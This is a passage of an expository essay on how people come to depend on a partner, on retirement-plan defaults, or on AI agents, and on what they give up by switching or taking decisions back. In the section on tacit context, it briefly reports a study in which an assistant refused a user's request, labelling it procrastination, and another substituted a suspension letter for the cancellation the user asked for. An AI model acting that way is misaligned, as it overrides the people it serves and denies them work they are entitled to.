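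Park and colleagues' larger test used mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three adjustable numbers, the model accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in scores. But they used internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, and all the scores predate ChatGPT. They also fed the adoption figures into the model instead of letting falling skill increase delegation. The good fit is therefore no evidence for the feedback between skill and delegation that can trap people.

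To test that feedback, Huang and Vishnoi propose recording how much people delegate and regularly giving them randomly chosen tasks to do without AI. The tasks are chosen randomly because Ruth's results would overstate her skill if she handled only the funds she understood. Researchers could then estimate the boundary and check whether people who start on opposite sides of it diverge. The model would lose support if early delegation had no effect on later skill among people who started out equally able, or if better AI did not move the boundary.

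A trial of free subscriptions could test whether temporary advantages have lasting effects. Researchers could randomly assign people to get a good agent free for one, three or nine months, and then charge them the full price. If Lambiotte is right, short offers should have little lasting effect, while many people should keep paying after long ones. Habit could produce the same result, so the researchers would also need to test people's unaided skill and offer some of them retraining. If retrained people cancelled no more often than the rest, lost skill would probably not be the reason they kept paying.

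## Household finances, and what happens when the partner who ran them dies

AI agents are too new for anyone to have relied on one for thirty years, but many people have let a husband or wife manage the household's money for longer than that. The partner who manages it usually knows what the other one wants, and also loses money if the investments do badly. When that partner dies, the survivor has to take back every financial decision at once.

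In *Aging and Strategic Learning*, the Federal Reserve economist Hsu (2011) used a 2008 survey of 224 older American couples to study how wives prepare for widowhood. The wives reported that the husband knew more about the family's finances in half of the couples, the wife knew more in 16 per cent, and both knew about the same amount in about a third. More than a third of the people surveyed said that both partners made the big decisions even though one knew more about the money. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, these couples share formal authority, but the partner who knows more probably has most of the real authority.

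Bellue, Doepke and Tertilt (2026) found that in 40 per cent of the Dutch couples they surveyed, at least one partner didn't fully know what the other earned. A surviving partner may therefore lack basic facts about the household's finances as well as the skill to manage them.

### Shared memory

The psychologist Daniel Wegner, who later worked with Sparrow on the "Google effects" experiments, used the term "transactive memory" for the way couples divide up knowledge. Each partner remembers some things in detail and, for the rest, only that the other one knows. A man who doesn't know where the candles are can still find them in a power cut by asking his wife. Couples sometimes agree on who will know what, as when one partner agrees to pay the bills and so becomes the one who knows about them. They also work it out from who seems more expert or who heard the news first.

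*Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Raymond and Erber, 1991) tested this on 59 dating couples. Each person studied 64 sentences on seven subjects, such as food and history, with either their own partner or a stranger. The pairs couldn't talk, but they expected a joint memory test. Without instructions on who should remember what, real couples recalled 31.4 items between them and pairs of strangers 27.6. When the researchers told each person which subjects to remember, the couples' total fell to 23.8, while the strangers' rose to 30.1. The couples apparently already had a system for dividing the subjects, and the assigned one interfered with it.

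The couples' advantage over strangers was barely statistically significant. The couples were also students, only about a fifth of whom lived together, and those who had been close for longer did no better. The experiment is therefore evidence that partners divide up the remembering, but it doesn't show that they depend on each other more with every year. People also didn't remember less themselves when they were with their partner. Without instructions, they recalled 18.9 items each, compared with 16.3 for people sitting with a stranger.

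Wegner and colleagues suggested that when a relationship ends, each person suddenly becomes the "de facto expert" on everything the other used to handle. They expected them to deal badly with new information in those areas for a while. This was conjecture, since they tested only couples who were still together.

### How one partner becomes the expert

In *On a Need-to-Know Basis*, the marketing researchers Ward and Lynch (2019) studied how one partner comes to know so much more about money than the other. They found that early in a relationship, financial knowledge doesn't predict which partner manages the finances. The job tends to go to the partner who does less of the other work, such as laundry or gardening. Ward added in McCombs School of Business' *Is Your Partner Wrecking Your Financial Literacy?* that it goes to the one "who hated it the least".

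In a review of the research for financial planners, the finance professor Tharp points out that this is roughly what comparative advantage predicts, since the partner who knows more about money may be needed more for other tasks. Tharp also reports that gender, age, wanting to manage the household's money and confidence in finding financial information were all associated with being the partner who managed it.

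Ability may matter more than Ward and Lynch suggest. In Hsu's couples, the spouse who knew more about the finances also had more education on average, by 0.6 years when it was the husband and 0.7 years when it was the wife. These couples had been married for an average of 39 years, so decades of practice could explain why that spouse scored better on a financial test. Practice is less likely to explain the difference in education, because people usually finish most of their schooling before they marry.

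Ward and Lynch asked people how long they had been with their partner and how much of the financial responsibility they had, and gave them 13 questions about finance. They interviewed roughly 275 people, according to Eisenberg in *Dangers Spouses Face When They're Left Out of Money Decisions*. People in longer relationships knew more if they had most of the responsibility, but not if they had little of it. Couples who split the work equally seemed to learn slightly over the years, but much less than a partner who did it all. The difference in financial knowledge between partners was not significant within the first five years, according to the trade magazine Financial Advisor, so a couple who looked for it early would probably find nothing wrong.

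It is less clear whether the other partner gets worse. Ward and Lynch's abstract reports only that people with little responsibility don't gain knowledge, whereas UT Austin News' *Gap in Financial Literacy Widens for Couples the Longer the Relationship Lasts* (2018) describes a decline. If their knowledge just stays the same, they have missed the chance to learn, like the students in Turkey who practised with the plain chatbot. As far as skill goes, taking the finances back would then be about as hard after thirty years as at the start, though the finances may have become more complicated.

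Ward and Lynch compared different people at different stages rather than following the same couples over time. They ruled out that partners had swapped roles, but Tharp warns that people who take on all of the finances may differ from those who take on none in ways that also affect how fast they learn.

An experiment gives better evidence that relying on a partner itself makes people learn less. The researchers gave people in new relationships false feedback about what their partner knew. Those who believed their partner was good on health but bad with money learned and remembered much more new financial information, even if they felt unsure of themselves. The experiment doesn't show that the effect builds up over decades, but it is hard to see why it would stop after the first year.

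In the last of their studies, Ward and Lynch had partners choose a car loan or an investment fund on their own. The partner with less responsibility for the finances chose worse, even with a chance to read expert information first. People who had left more of the finances to their partner for longer were the least likely to read it. Ward and Lynch call this "double trouble", because these people know little about finances and also avoid the information that would make up for it.

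This result has at least two possible explanations. Years of delegation may make people avoid financial information, which would be a delegation ratchet. Or people who hate reading about loans may have handed over the finances early for that reason. The people in the study also still had a partner. By Ward and Lynch's own theory, people learn about money when they need to, so someone who skipped the reading in a study might do it carefully after their partner dies.

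The arrangement has benefits in the meantime. In the research, people who handled all of the household's finances were the most knowledgeable, and their partners gain from their good decisions. Ward and Lynch see no problem as long as the couple stays together, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Relying on Your Partner for Household Money Matters Creates Vulnerability Over Time*.

### Why a wife might learn late

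Hsu starts from the fact that wives usually outlive their husbands. About three quarters of American marriages that don't end in divorce leave the wife a widow, and Hsu calculates that widowhood lasts about nine years on average. A wife whose husband manages the money therefore has good reason to learn about it eventually, but little reason to start early in the marriage.

In her model, financial knowledge is of no use to the wife until her husband dies, and then it benefits her every year for the rest of her life. Learning early has two disadvantages. The benefit is further away, so she values it less, and she forgets some of what she learned before she can use it. If a lesson is worth *V* on the day she is widowed, learning it *n* years earlier is worth

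[*β*(1 − *δ*)]*ⁿ* × *V*

where *β* measures her patience and *δ* is the share of unused knowledge she loses each year. Hsu uses 0.97 for *β* and 0.03 for *δ*, so the value falls by about 6 per cent for every year that she learns too soon.

| Years before she is widowed | Value of a lesson worth 100 on the day |
|---|---|
| 30 | 16 |
| 15 | 40 |
| 5 | 74 |
| 0 | 100 |

If the lesson takes effort that she values at 50, she should learn it about 11 years before she expects to be widowed. She also shouldn't leave all the learning to the last year, because in the model each extra lesson takes more effort than the one before. Someone who knows nothing about her pension at 45 may be waiting for the right time.

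To test this, Hsu compared wives' and husbands' scores on 24 questions about subjects such as compound interest, inflation and shares. The wives scored 0.37 standard deviations lower on average. The gap was about 0.04 standard deviations smaller for each year closer a wife was to her expected widowhood, calculated from life tables. At that rate, an average wife would close the gap in just under nine years, and she could expect nearly 15 years before being widowed. Hsu estimates that almost 80 per cent of the wives would catch up before their expected widowhood.

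That figure is uncertain because of the sample's size. The true rate could be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.08 a year, and at half the estimated rate the average wife would need 17 years. Hsu also applied one rate to everyone. When she split the couples by wealth, the rate was 0.07 a year in the richer half and close to zero in the poorer half, though both estimates are rough. Wives with little money may have less to gain from learning about investments, but they are also less able to afford a mistake.

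The gap between wives and husbands could also narrow because men's memories decline with age. Hsu's estimate held up when she controlled for four tests of memory and reasoning. But the gap shrank almost as fast on one of those tests, which involves picking the missing piece of a pattern, a skill few women would practise to prepare for widowhood. Her stronger evidence against this explanation comes from a second survey, which followed 4,815 married women for up to eight years. With each year that widowhood came closer, a woman became about 2 percentage points more likely to follow the stock market. A decline in her husband's memory can't directly cause that, though following the market is only a rough sign of knowing how to manage money.

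Ward and Lynch found that the gap grows with the length of the relationship, while Hsu found that it shrinks with the husband's age. Both can be true if wives fall behind for decades and then catch up late, as Hsu's model predicts. But the two results conflict for couples in their seventies who have been together for fifty years, and only a study that followed the same couples into old age could show which is right for them.

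### After the death

Neither team followed widows through their first years alone, so neither measured how many mistakes the widows made, how much debt they ran up or how long they took to recover. Hsu describes poor economic outcomes as common among widows and suggests that some lost their husbands too early to have prepared. This is plausible, but a widow may also be poorer because her husband's pension stopped or he had managed the money badly. Comparing women whose husbands died suddenly with those whose husbands died after a long illness would help separate these causes, though a long illness can also use up a family's savings.

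Many survivors probably hand the decisions to someone else rather than take them back. Lynch told Financial Planning that people are likely to turn to advisers after a death or a separation, and Hsu mentions adult children as another option. A widow still has to know enough to choose an honest adviser and to notice if he is cheating her.

Widowers may have a similar problem with their health. Hsu cites surveys in which 60 to 80 per cent of American women were the main decision-makers on their family's health care, including choosing doctors and insurance. Since men are much less likely to outlive their wives, they have less reason to learn this in advance.

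Some husbands lose the ability to manage money long before they die. Earlier work by Hsu and the economist Robert Willis found that the other spouse eventually takes over, but often well after the couple's money troubles have begun. *Older Wives Manage the Finances if Husbands Decline*, from the Center for Retirement Research, describes more recent research that found wives become more competent with money when they see their husbands declining. These wives at least have some warning, and their husbands can often still explain where the accounts are.

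### If the partner is an AI agent

The wives in Hsu's model can wait to learn because they have a fair idea of when they will need the knowledge. Ruth has no life table for estimating when she will lose her agent. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of disappearing in any given year, however long she has had it. By Hsu's formula, a lesson worth 100 on the day the agent disappears is worth only about 47 to Ruth now, and the same in every later year that she still has the agent. If learning it takes time and effort worth 50, it is never worthwhile to learn it in advance. Yet she has a 40 per cent chance of needing it within ten years.

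If the yearly chance were 10 per cent, the lesson would be worth 65 and she should learn it today. So when the end could come at any time, a sensible person learns either at once or not at all. The late learning that Hsu found depends on an approaching date.

A company that announced a closing date would give Ruth a reason to start learning, but perhaps not enough time. The average wife in Hsu's survey would need almost nine years to catch up with her husband. Those wives were in no hurry, so Ruth could surely learn faster if she had to, but she would struggle to learn to manage a pension with a month's notice.

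The agent might be a better teacher than most husbands, since it could explain every fund Ruth owns as often as she liked, but she would have to ask while it still worked. Eisenberg reports that Ward advises couples to pass on "general awareness" over time, and adds that the partner in charge should print out a list of accounts, policies and passwords. Ruth can have such a list printed this afternoon, but it would show only what she owns, not whether she should keep it.

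Ruth is better off than a widow in one way, because another company's agent could take over her savings the same day. She would be worse off if no replacement were available or affordable. A widow who never looked at the investments may have run the rest of the household for forty years, and she still knows how to do that. Ruth's agent handles her savings, food, calendar, doctors and friends, and she could lose its help with all five at once.

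An agent that slowly got worse might be harder to deal with than one that vanished. A wife can notice her husband's decline when he repeats a story or gets lost on the way home, long before she looks at a bank statement. If an update made Ruth's agent worse at choosing funds, it might still order the right milk, and she would see no sign of the problem except in her savings.

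## Defaults and inertia in retirement saving

Ruth chose to use an agent, but millions of American employees have handed over decisions about their retirement savings by doing nothing, because the default choices in their employer's plan apply unless they object. People tend to keep whatever option applies unless they act, which economists call the default effect. Retirement plans are a good place to study it because many employers have changed their defaults, and the plans' records show what employees did next.

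### How the defaults work

The usual American workplace retirement plan is the 401(k), a savings account with tax advantages. The employee pays in a share of her salary, and the employer often adds a contribution, called the "match". In an opt-in plan, she saves nothing until she signs up. Under automatic enrolment, the employer signs her up at a preset rate, and she can change the rate or leave at any time. The preset rate is usually between 3 and 6 per cent of pay (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024, *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*).

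Many plans add automatic escalation, which raises the contribution rate every year, typically by one percentage point, until it reaches a cap. An employee who earns $50,000 and starts at 3 per cent contributes $1,500 in her first year. If the cap is 10 per cent and she never objects, she contributes $5,000 a year on the same salary after seven increases.

The plan also has to invest the money, and the default is nearly always a target-date fund, a mix of shares and bonds with a retirement year in its name, such as 2055. As that year approaches, the manager gradually reduces the risk on a schedule called the "glide path". According to *Target-date funds and portfolio choice in 401(k) plans*, the year acts as an implicit recommendation. Employees no longer have to work out which funds to combine, only when they expect to retire.

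### The founding study

Madrian and Shea (2000) started the modern research on savings defaults with *The Power of Suggestion*, a study of a large American company that had begun to enrol new employees in its retirement plan automatically. Among employees who had been there for 3 to 15 months, participation rose from 37 to 86 per cent. Nearly two-thirds of those enrolled automatically had kept both the default contribution rate and the default investments. Madrian and Shea thought that some of them had put off deciding and that others had taken the default as advice.

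The finding influenced American law. Congress encouraged automatic enrolment in 2006 and passed a law in 2022 requiring most new plans to use it, along with escalation. But Madrian and Shea had observed people for 15 months at most, which is too short to tell whether they would stay with the default or were just slow to leave it.

### Why people stay

Effort is the most obvious reason people keep a default, though filling in the form may be the smallest part of that effort. *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) reports an experiment with 949 employees of Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator. A lottery set each employee's default contribution to a savings account at either 5 per cent of salary or zero. Anyone could change the rate with a phone call or a text message. Two months later, employees who had started at 5 per cent were still 40 percentage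 points more likely to be saving than those who had started at zero.

The researchers then tried several ways of getting people to move away from their default. Reminders didn't work. Only a financial consultation did, and the part of it most closely linked to switching helped employees calculate how much they would save at different rates. The hard part was apparently working out what to do instead. Ruth might have the same difficulty even with an agent she could switch off in one tap.

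People also procrastinate. In a 2001 survey that Beshears and colleagues describe, 68 per cent of employees at a large company felt they were saving too little and 24 per cent planned to save more soon, but only 3 per cent did. Another employer first made new employees choose a rate by a deadline, then later let them sign up whenever they liked. Participation after three months was 28 percentage points higher with the deadline, and employees without one took two and a half years to reach the same level. If procrastination keeps Ruth from taking a decision back, a deadline might be enough to help her.

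Employees may also stay at the default rate because they assume their employer chose it for a good reason. This can't explain the Afghan result, since a public lottery set the rates there. A default can therefore work without looking like advice, though looking like advice may still help. In *Who Is Easier to Nudge*, which includes two firms that changed their default rate, low-income employees were more likely than others to adopt the new rate as their own target.

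Finally, some people stay because they would have chosen the default anyway. A default that suits almost nobody is a good test of how many people stay for other reasons. *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* covers an employer that matched only contributions above 12 per cent, which made 12 per cent a poor rate to stop at. A year after joining, 25 per cent of employees were still contributing at that rate, compared with about half at the default in plans with lower defaults. People leave bad defaults faster, but some still stay. Those who stayed at 12 per cent earned about a third less than one would expect of people saving that much, so they were mainly the employees who could least afford it.

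### How much of the effect lasts

Automatic enrolment adds much less to people's savings than the first year suggests. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, used nine natural experiments at firms that introduced automatic enrolment, escalation or both between 2005 and 2011. The new rules applied only to new employees, so the researchers could compare 62,430 people who joined in the year after the change with 55,937 who joined in the year before. They estimated that automatic enrolment raised saving by a lasting 0.6 per cent of income, and escalation by 0.2 per cent.

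For the four firms that introduced only automatic enrolment, the estimate shrinks as it takes in more of what happens later.

| What the estimate takes into account | Increase in saving, as a share of income |
|---|---|
| Contributions in the first year, projected forward | 2.2% |
| Contributions over five years | 1.8% |
| Also, employer money that people forfeit by leaving early | 1.5% |
| Also, savings that people withdraw | 0.6% |

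For someone who earns $50,000, the first estimate amounts to $1,100 a year and the last to $300. The largest drop comes from withdrawals, which people make almost entirely when they leave the firm. Across the nine firms, departing employees took out 42 per cent of their savings as cash. Starting a new job seems to make people reconsider a decision they had left alone for years.

But some of these withdrawals were defaults too. If a departing employee had less than $1,000 in her account, the employer could close it and send her a cheque without asking. Almost all the money in such accounts left the retirement system, compared with about half the money in accounts just above $1,000, where employees had more say.

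People also changed their contributions fairly often while they stayed in the job. Those who had to sign up raised their contributions faster than those the firm had enrolled, which accounts for the fall from 2.2 to 1.8 per cent. At the firms with only automatic enrolment, about half of the employees who were still there after five years had changed their contribution rate at least twice since their fourth month.

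Employees often refused escalation as well. In a larger group of 21 plans, only 43 per cent of employees accepted the increase on the first date, 36 per cent on the second and 29 per cent on the third. These figures somewhat understate acceptance, because Choi and colleagues counted employees as accepting only if their rate rose by one point on the date, so anyone who had already chosen a rate above the cap counted as refusing. At one firm, 17 per cent of all employees accepted the first increase, but 43 per cent of those below the cap did. At two others, leaving out employees above the cap made little difference.

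Acceptance also varies between plans. Choi and colleagues cite acceptance rates of 63, 63 and 60 per cent after one, two and three years in plans run by the investment company Vanguard, and suggest that the employees they studied may have found the escalation dates harder to miss. In Britain, opt-outs didn't rise significantly when the minimum pension contribution went from 2 to 5 and then to 8 per cent of income. But employees who opted out also lost an employer contribution, which had grown from 1 to 3 per cent.

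### Why so few people change their funds

Employees are far less likely to change their investments than their contributions. Vanguard's *How America Saves*, published in June 2026, covers 4.6 million accounts. At the end of 2025, 61 per cent of participants had all their money in a single target-date fund. In total, 69 per cent had left their whole mix of investments to professionals, through a target-date fund, another balanced fund or an account managed by an adviser, up from 9 per cent in 2005. Only about 1 per cent of those wholly in a target-date fund made any trade during 2025, compared with 13 per cent of people who chose their own investments.

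In the same year, 24 per cent of participants changed their contributions themselves. Fourteen per cent raised them, 8 per cent lowered them and 2 per cent stopped contributing. Another 31 per cent had an automatic increase.

Employers probably caused most of the rise from 9 to 69 per cent by changing the default, rather than a delegation ratchet in which people hand over more each year. Many newer employees had never chosen their own funds, so they had no decision to hand over. People in a single target-date fund have typically been in their job for 4 years, compared with 14 for those who choose their own funds.

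Employees have good reason to watch their contributions more closely than how their savings are invested, because a higher contribution reduces every pay packet. For someone who earns $60,000 a year, paid twice a month, an extra percentage point takes $25 before tax out of each payment, and she may need that money for the rent. If a fund manager moves 1 per cent of her savings from shares to bonds, the employee still has as much to spend and probably never finds out.

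The fund's choices are also usually sensible. Over the five years to the end of 2025, nine in ten target-date investors earned between 5.6 and 13.2 per cent a year. The same range for people who chose their own investments was 2.6 to 14.2 per cent, so some did slightly better and others much worse. The proportion of participants with a large part of their savings in their own employer's shares, who could lose their job and their pension together, fell from 18 per cent in 2005 to 2 per cent in 2025.

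People change their contributions more often than their investments, but this doesn't seem to be because investments are harder to change. Choukhmane and de Silva (2024), in *What Drives Investors' Portfolio Choices?*, estimated that changing investments is as much trouble as paying $156, and changing contributions as much as paying $488.

Choukhmane and de Silva also found a way to tell whether people keep a default because they agree with it or because of inertia. Six firms had by default put new employees' savings into a money market fund, which is very safe and holds no shares, and then switched the default to a target-date fund. Of the employees who started in the money market fund, 42 per cent moved into shares within a year. Only 5 per cent of those who started in the target-date fund moved out of shares. Both groups could change funds equally easily, so most people in the target-date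 fund were probably content to hold shares.

The researchers estimate that 94 per cent of these employees would have held shares if changing funds had taken no effort. If so, about half of those who started in the money market fund wanted shares and still had none in their account a year later. Inertia was probably just as common among those who started in the target-date fund, but it mostly kept them in a fund they wanted.

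This estimate assumes that defaults don't change what people want. People who moved away from either default chose similar amounts of shares, which supports that assumption. But the Afghan experiment suggests that defaults can do so. After six months, the company ended the matching payments that some employees had received and asked everyone to decide whether to go on saving. Those who had started at 5 per cent were more likely to continue, and they still had larger balances two years later. People may therefore be content with target-date funds partly because they have been in one.

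### A switching cost of $250

A modest amount of trouble can account for much of the inertia about contributions. In *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, Choukhmane (2025) used data from over 100 American plans to estimate that a switching cost of about $250 per change would produce the behaviour he observed. This figure covers everything that puts people off, including the form, the attention it takes and the work of finding a better rate. It therefore combines several of the reasons above and doesn't show which matters most.

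Earlier studies had put the cost of signing up in the thousands of dollars. If an employee misses $1,000 a year in tax relief and matching money by not signing up, waiting costs her less than that, because she can make up for some of the delay by contributing more later. Her delay therefore doesn't show that avoiding the sign-up is worth more than $1,000 to her. Choukhmane's 2019 draft reports that, after three years, the typical employee who had to sign up had contributed as much in total as the typical employee whose firm had enrolled her. The matching money is also worth less to a new employee because she may leave the firm before it is hers to keep.

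If Ruth also values the trouble of finding a better fund at $250, she might reasonably not bother for one that earned her only $50 more a year, since it would take five years to make up for the trouble. But if her present fund were costing her $1,000 a year, $250 of trouble would not be enough to justify or explain her keeping it. She might not have noticed the loss, or she might be unable to tell which fund was better.

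This kind of cost is also not a delegation ratchet. In Choukhmane's model, a change costs the same in the tenth year as in the first, and the longer people stay in a job, the more of them have had a good reason to make one. The employees who started in the money market fund kept moving into shares for years. Inertia delayed them, but having the default did not make it harder to leave. The cost would act as a ratchet only if something else, such as lost skill, raised it over time.

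One result in the 2019 draft could fit a ratchet. Among British workers who had to sign up for the pension at a new job, those whose last employer had enrolled them automatically were about 12 percentage points less likely to join than those whose last employer hadn't yet begun automatic enrolment. They may have got used to an employer enrolling them. But they also had more savings from the last job, so they could better afford to wait, and Choukhmane's model explains why people save less later without any change in habits.

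### From funds to agents

Ruth will probably treat her agent's decisions much as employees treat their pensions. She is more likely to take back the shopping after a high grocery bill than to take back her savings because they are in a slightly worse fund. She will probably also keep the agent's default settings, such as how much it may spend without asking, for the same reasons. A new phone or a rise in the subscription price might prompt her to review them, as a new job prompts employees to review their pensions.

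Only 1 per cent of target-date investors traded, but this is a poor guide to how many people would take decisions back from an agent. People are supposed to buy a target-date fund and leave it alone, and the evidence from the six firms suggests that most of them are happy with it. An investor who never trades may have had no reason to revisit a good decision.

She also knows roughly what she has agreed to. A target-date fund follows a fixed rule, so she can check the glide path today to see how much of her money will be in shares in 2040. Ruth's agent has discretion. It could sell her shares after a week of bad news, or buy a kind of investment that didn't exist when she installed it, so being satisfied with its choices so far gives her less reason to leave it alone next year. Thousands of people hold the same target-date fund, and their employers have reason to compare it with others. If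 the agent makes an odd choice for Ruth alone, she may be the only person who could notice.

Researchers could use AI agents to repeat the comparison from the six firms. They could randomly start new users with either an agent that keeps all their savings in cash or one that invests them in a sensible mixture, and make both equally easy to change. If many people left the cash agent and few left the other, those who stayed with the mixture would probably be content with it. If hardly anyone left either agent, many of the people with savings in cash would probably have stayed because they hadn't looked.

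## What an agent has learned about its principal as a cost of leaving

An AI agent keeps learning about its principal, so a principal who leaves gives up more each year, whereas leaving a pension default may get no harder with time. After three years, Ruth's agent has learned that she is allergic to penicillin and that she says yes to her sister even in a busy week. If she leaves, she loses the use of this knowledge. The owner of the second garden centre had the same problem with the accountant who kept more and more information about the business in her head.

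### Switching costs and tacit context

Lost skill is one source of switching costs. Another, described in Klemperer's *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005), is that a customer who changes suppliers may have to repeat an investment already made in the old one, such as learning its software. *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, by Farrell and Klemperer, explains that customers may therefore stay with a supplier even after a rival becomes more efficient, and that the supplier can charge them more. Because existing customers are so profitable, firms compete hard for new ones with introductory offers and price wars. Farrell and Klemperer think this early competition can adequately replace ordinary competition, so lock-in doesn't always leave customers worse off overall.

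Ruth's investment is the time she has spent answering her agent's questions and correcting its mistakes. Suppose the agent makes 100 small decisions a month and asks her about 5 of them. An equally capable new agent would ask about 40 in its first month, and the excess over 5 would halve each month after that. It would ask about 70 extra questions in all (35 + 17.5 + 8.75 and so on). At two minutes each, with her time worth $20 an hour, answering them would cost her about $47, so the old agent is worth that much more to her than the new one.

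The $47 is far less than the $250 or so that seems to keep people from changing their pension contributions. If the new agent saved her $5 a month, she would make it up in under ten months. But the figure leaves out the cost of mistakes, and a new agent that let her health insurance lapse would cost her much more.

Some of what the old agent knows may not exist in any form Ruth could pass on. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example of recognising a face without being able to say how. He called this tacit knowledge. Tacit context is what an agent has learned about its principal that isn't written down anywhere the principal can read or export it. This is broader than Polanyi's idea because it includes things that anyone could have put into words but nobody did.

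An old agent's knowledge can also be out of date. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) distinguishes the facts an assistant stores about a user from the expectations it forms by connecting them. When one user asked for a last image prompt, the assistant listed the earlier "final" attempts, called the requests procrastination and refused. In an experiment with 360 people, an assistant instructed to cancel an arrangement instead gave some participants a letter that only suspended it. Three quarters of those participants sent the letter. Only 11 of the senders still reported wanting to cancel, so the letter may have changed the others' minds. A principal who has changed might do better with a new agent that has no history with her.

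People don't yet seem very attached to one assistant. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users and found that four in five had tried a second assistant and about 43 per cent relied on different ones for different kinds of task. But people who try a second assistant may keep the first, and the survey doesn't show whether leaving gets harder with time. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) proposes that it does, particularly for people who have told an assistant about their relationships and worries, but leaves this for others to test.

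### How assistants remember

Loomba and Leong (2026) explain in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that an assistant that seems to remember a user is reading selected notes about her. The underlying model is usually the same for every user. Software saves text about each user separately and adds the relevant parts to the model's input when she writes.

Users ask for very few of these notes. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined ChatGPT's memories of 65 people and found that the users had asked for only 4.1 per cent of them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found a similar share, 4.6 per cent, among 7,051 memory updates. The system extracted the rest from conversation without a request. After a user deletes a chat, a memory summary that ChatGPT built from it can survive for another 30 days, according to *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026).

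If Ruth switches to another company's agent, the new model has to work from the old one's notes. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested this with two small models, Llama and Qwen, and 48 invented histories. Each model recorded every history both in free-form notes and in a fixed structure, with entries such as "project A, deadline, Friday". Both models then answered 160 questions about each history.

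| Form of memory | Model answering | Correct, using its own record | Correct, using the other's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Free-form notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Fixed structure | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| Fixed structure | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Llama did better with Qwen's notes than with its own, because Qwen had left out less. Moving to a new agent therefore doesn't always lose knowledge, and the fixed structure lost almost none in either direction. But this structure suited the invented histories, which were facts with definite answers, and it would be harder to design one for Ruth's taste in holidays.

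Information that the notes left out could not be recovered unless someone had kept the original history. Rewriting the old notes never brought a model back to 90 per cent of the accuracy it had with its own notes. With the full history, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases, at a typical cost of about 76 cents. Llama never did, because it ran out of space before finishing. Larger models might do better, but they couldn't recover facts missing from the notes either.

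### What Ruth can move to another company

By late 2026, changing assistants had become fairly easy. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, Ruth can ask her old assistant to list what it remembers and paste the answer into Gemini, or download her full chat history and upload it as a file of up to 5 gigabytes. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that Meta also accepts chat files from other services, and that most major chatbots let people download their conversations. It also describes Selective Memory, a free tool from the Center for Democracy and Technology that flags sensitive conversations so people can leave them behind.

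Claude can import memory from a pasted summary. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work. It might keep Ruth's preferred spreadsheet layout but lose her friends' names. Users can at least check what was imported, because they can read the memory exactly as Claude sees it.

The computing cost of moving a long history is also small. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compared the cost of sending the same history of 200,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, to an old provider and a new one. The first request to the new provider cost about 26 times as much as a further request to the old one, which had already processed the history. But to process the history from scratch, the old provider charged about 1.8 times as much as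 the new one. The 26-fold gap therefore reflects the old provider's discount for history it has already processed, which Ruth would lose only once, on her first request after moving.

The memory Ruth exports may be less faithful than it looks. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) points out that an exported memory contains "less what you said than what a system decided you meant". If the old assistant wrongly concluded that Ruth dislikes her brother, the new one may start from the same mistake. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) proposes keeping such memories on a server the user chooses, where every assistant could read and add to them. Ruth could then change assistants without exporting anything, but a mistake would spread to all of them.

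### What the law covers

A data portability right lets a person request a copy of her data in a structured, machine-readable format and send it to another company, as Bird, Collins and colleagues explain. In the European Union, according to The AI Downside's *Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?* (2026), this right covers data a user provided and data a company observed about her. It doesn't cover what the system inferred. If Ruth lived in France, she could demand a portable copy of her messages and purchases, but not of the agent's conclusion that she worries about money.

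The separate right of access, in Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, is broader. It entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* used ChatGPT histories that users had requested under this right and then donated. Ruth could use the right to read an inference the company had stored about her, but it doesn't require the company to send that inference to a competitor.

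Neither right gives Ruth the model itself. The Data Transfer Initiative, which promotes portability, argued in *Digging in on personal AI portability* (2024) that differences between models probably affect a user's experience far more than personal data does. If so, even a perfect export wouldn't give her the same agent elsewhere. Legal rights don't guarantee working features either. In April 2026, Google's import tool was unavailable in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, where users have some of the strongest data rights.

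### Changing agents or deciding for oneself

Everything described so far helps Ruth change agents, but it helps much less if she wants to make the decisions herself, because a file that the next agent can read may be of little use to a person. A model can process a history of 200,000 tokens, or about 150,000 words, in one request. Ruth would need ten hours to read it at 250 words a minute.

A summary is quicker to read, but it tends to leave out reasons. The prompt Anthropic recommends for people leaving another assistant is a request for instructions, personal details, projects, tools, preferences and any other stored context. It includes no question about why the old assistant chose one course over another.

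Ruth also lacks different knowledge than a new agent would. A new agent would have to learn her preferences, while she already knows that she hates early appointments. But she doesn't know how her affairs stand, because her current agent has been handling them for her.

| What has built up | If she changes agents | If she decides for herself |
|---|---|---|
| Stored facts, such as her allergy | She can export them in minutes | She can read them |
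| Logs of past decisions | She can export them if the company kept them | They help mainly if they include reasons |
| Inferred preferences | She can export some, and the new agent has to relearn the rest | She mostly doesn't need them |
| Working relations with other people's agents | The new agent has to build them again | She loses them |
| Her own habits, such as leaving the post unopened | She can keep them | She has to change them |

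Working relations between agents are the most speculative item, since few agents yet deal with each other regularly. Ruth's agent might learn that a plumber's agent always lowers its price on the second request. A new agent could discover this in a few jobs.

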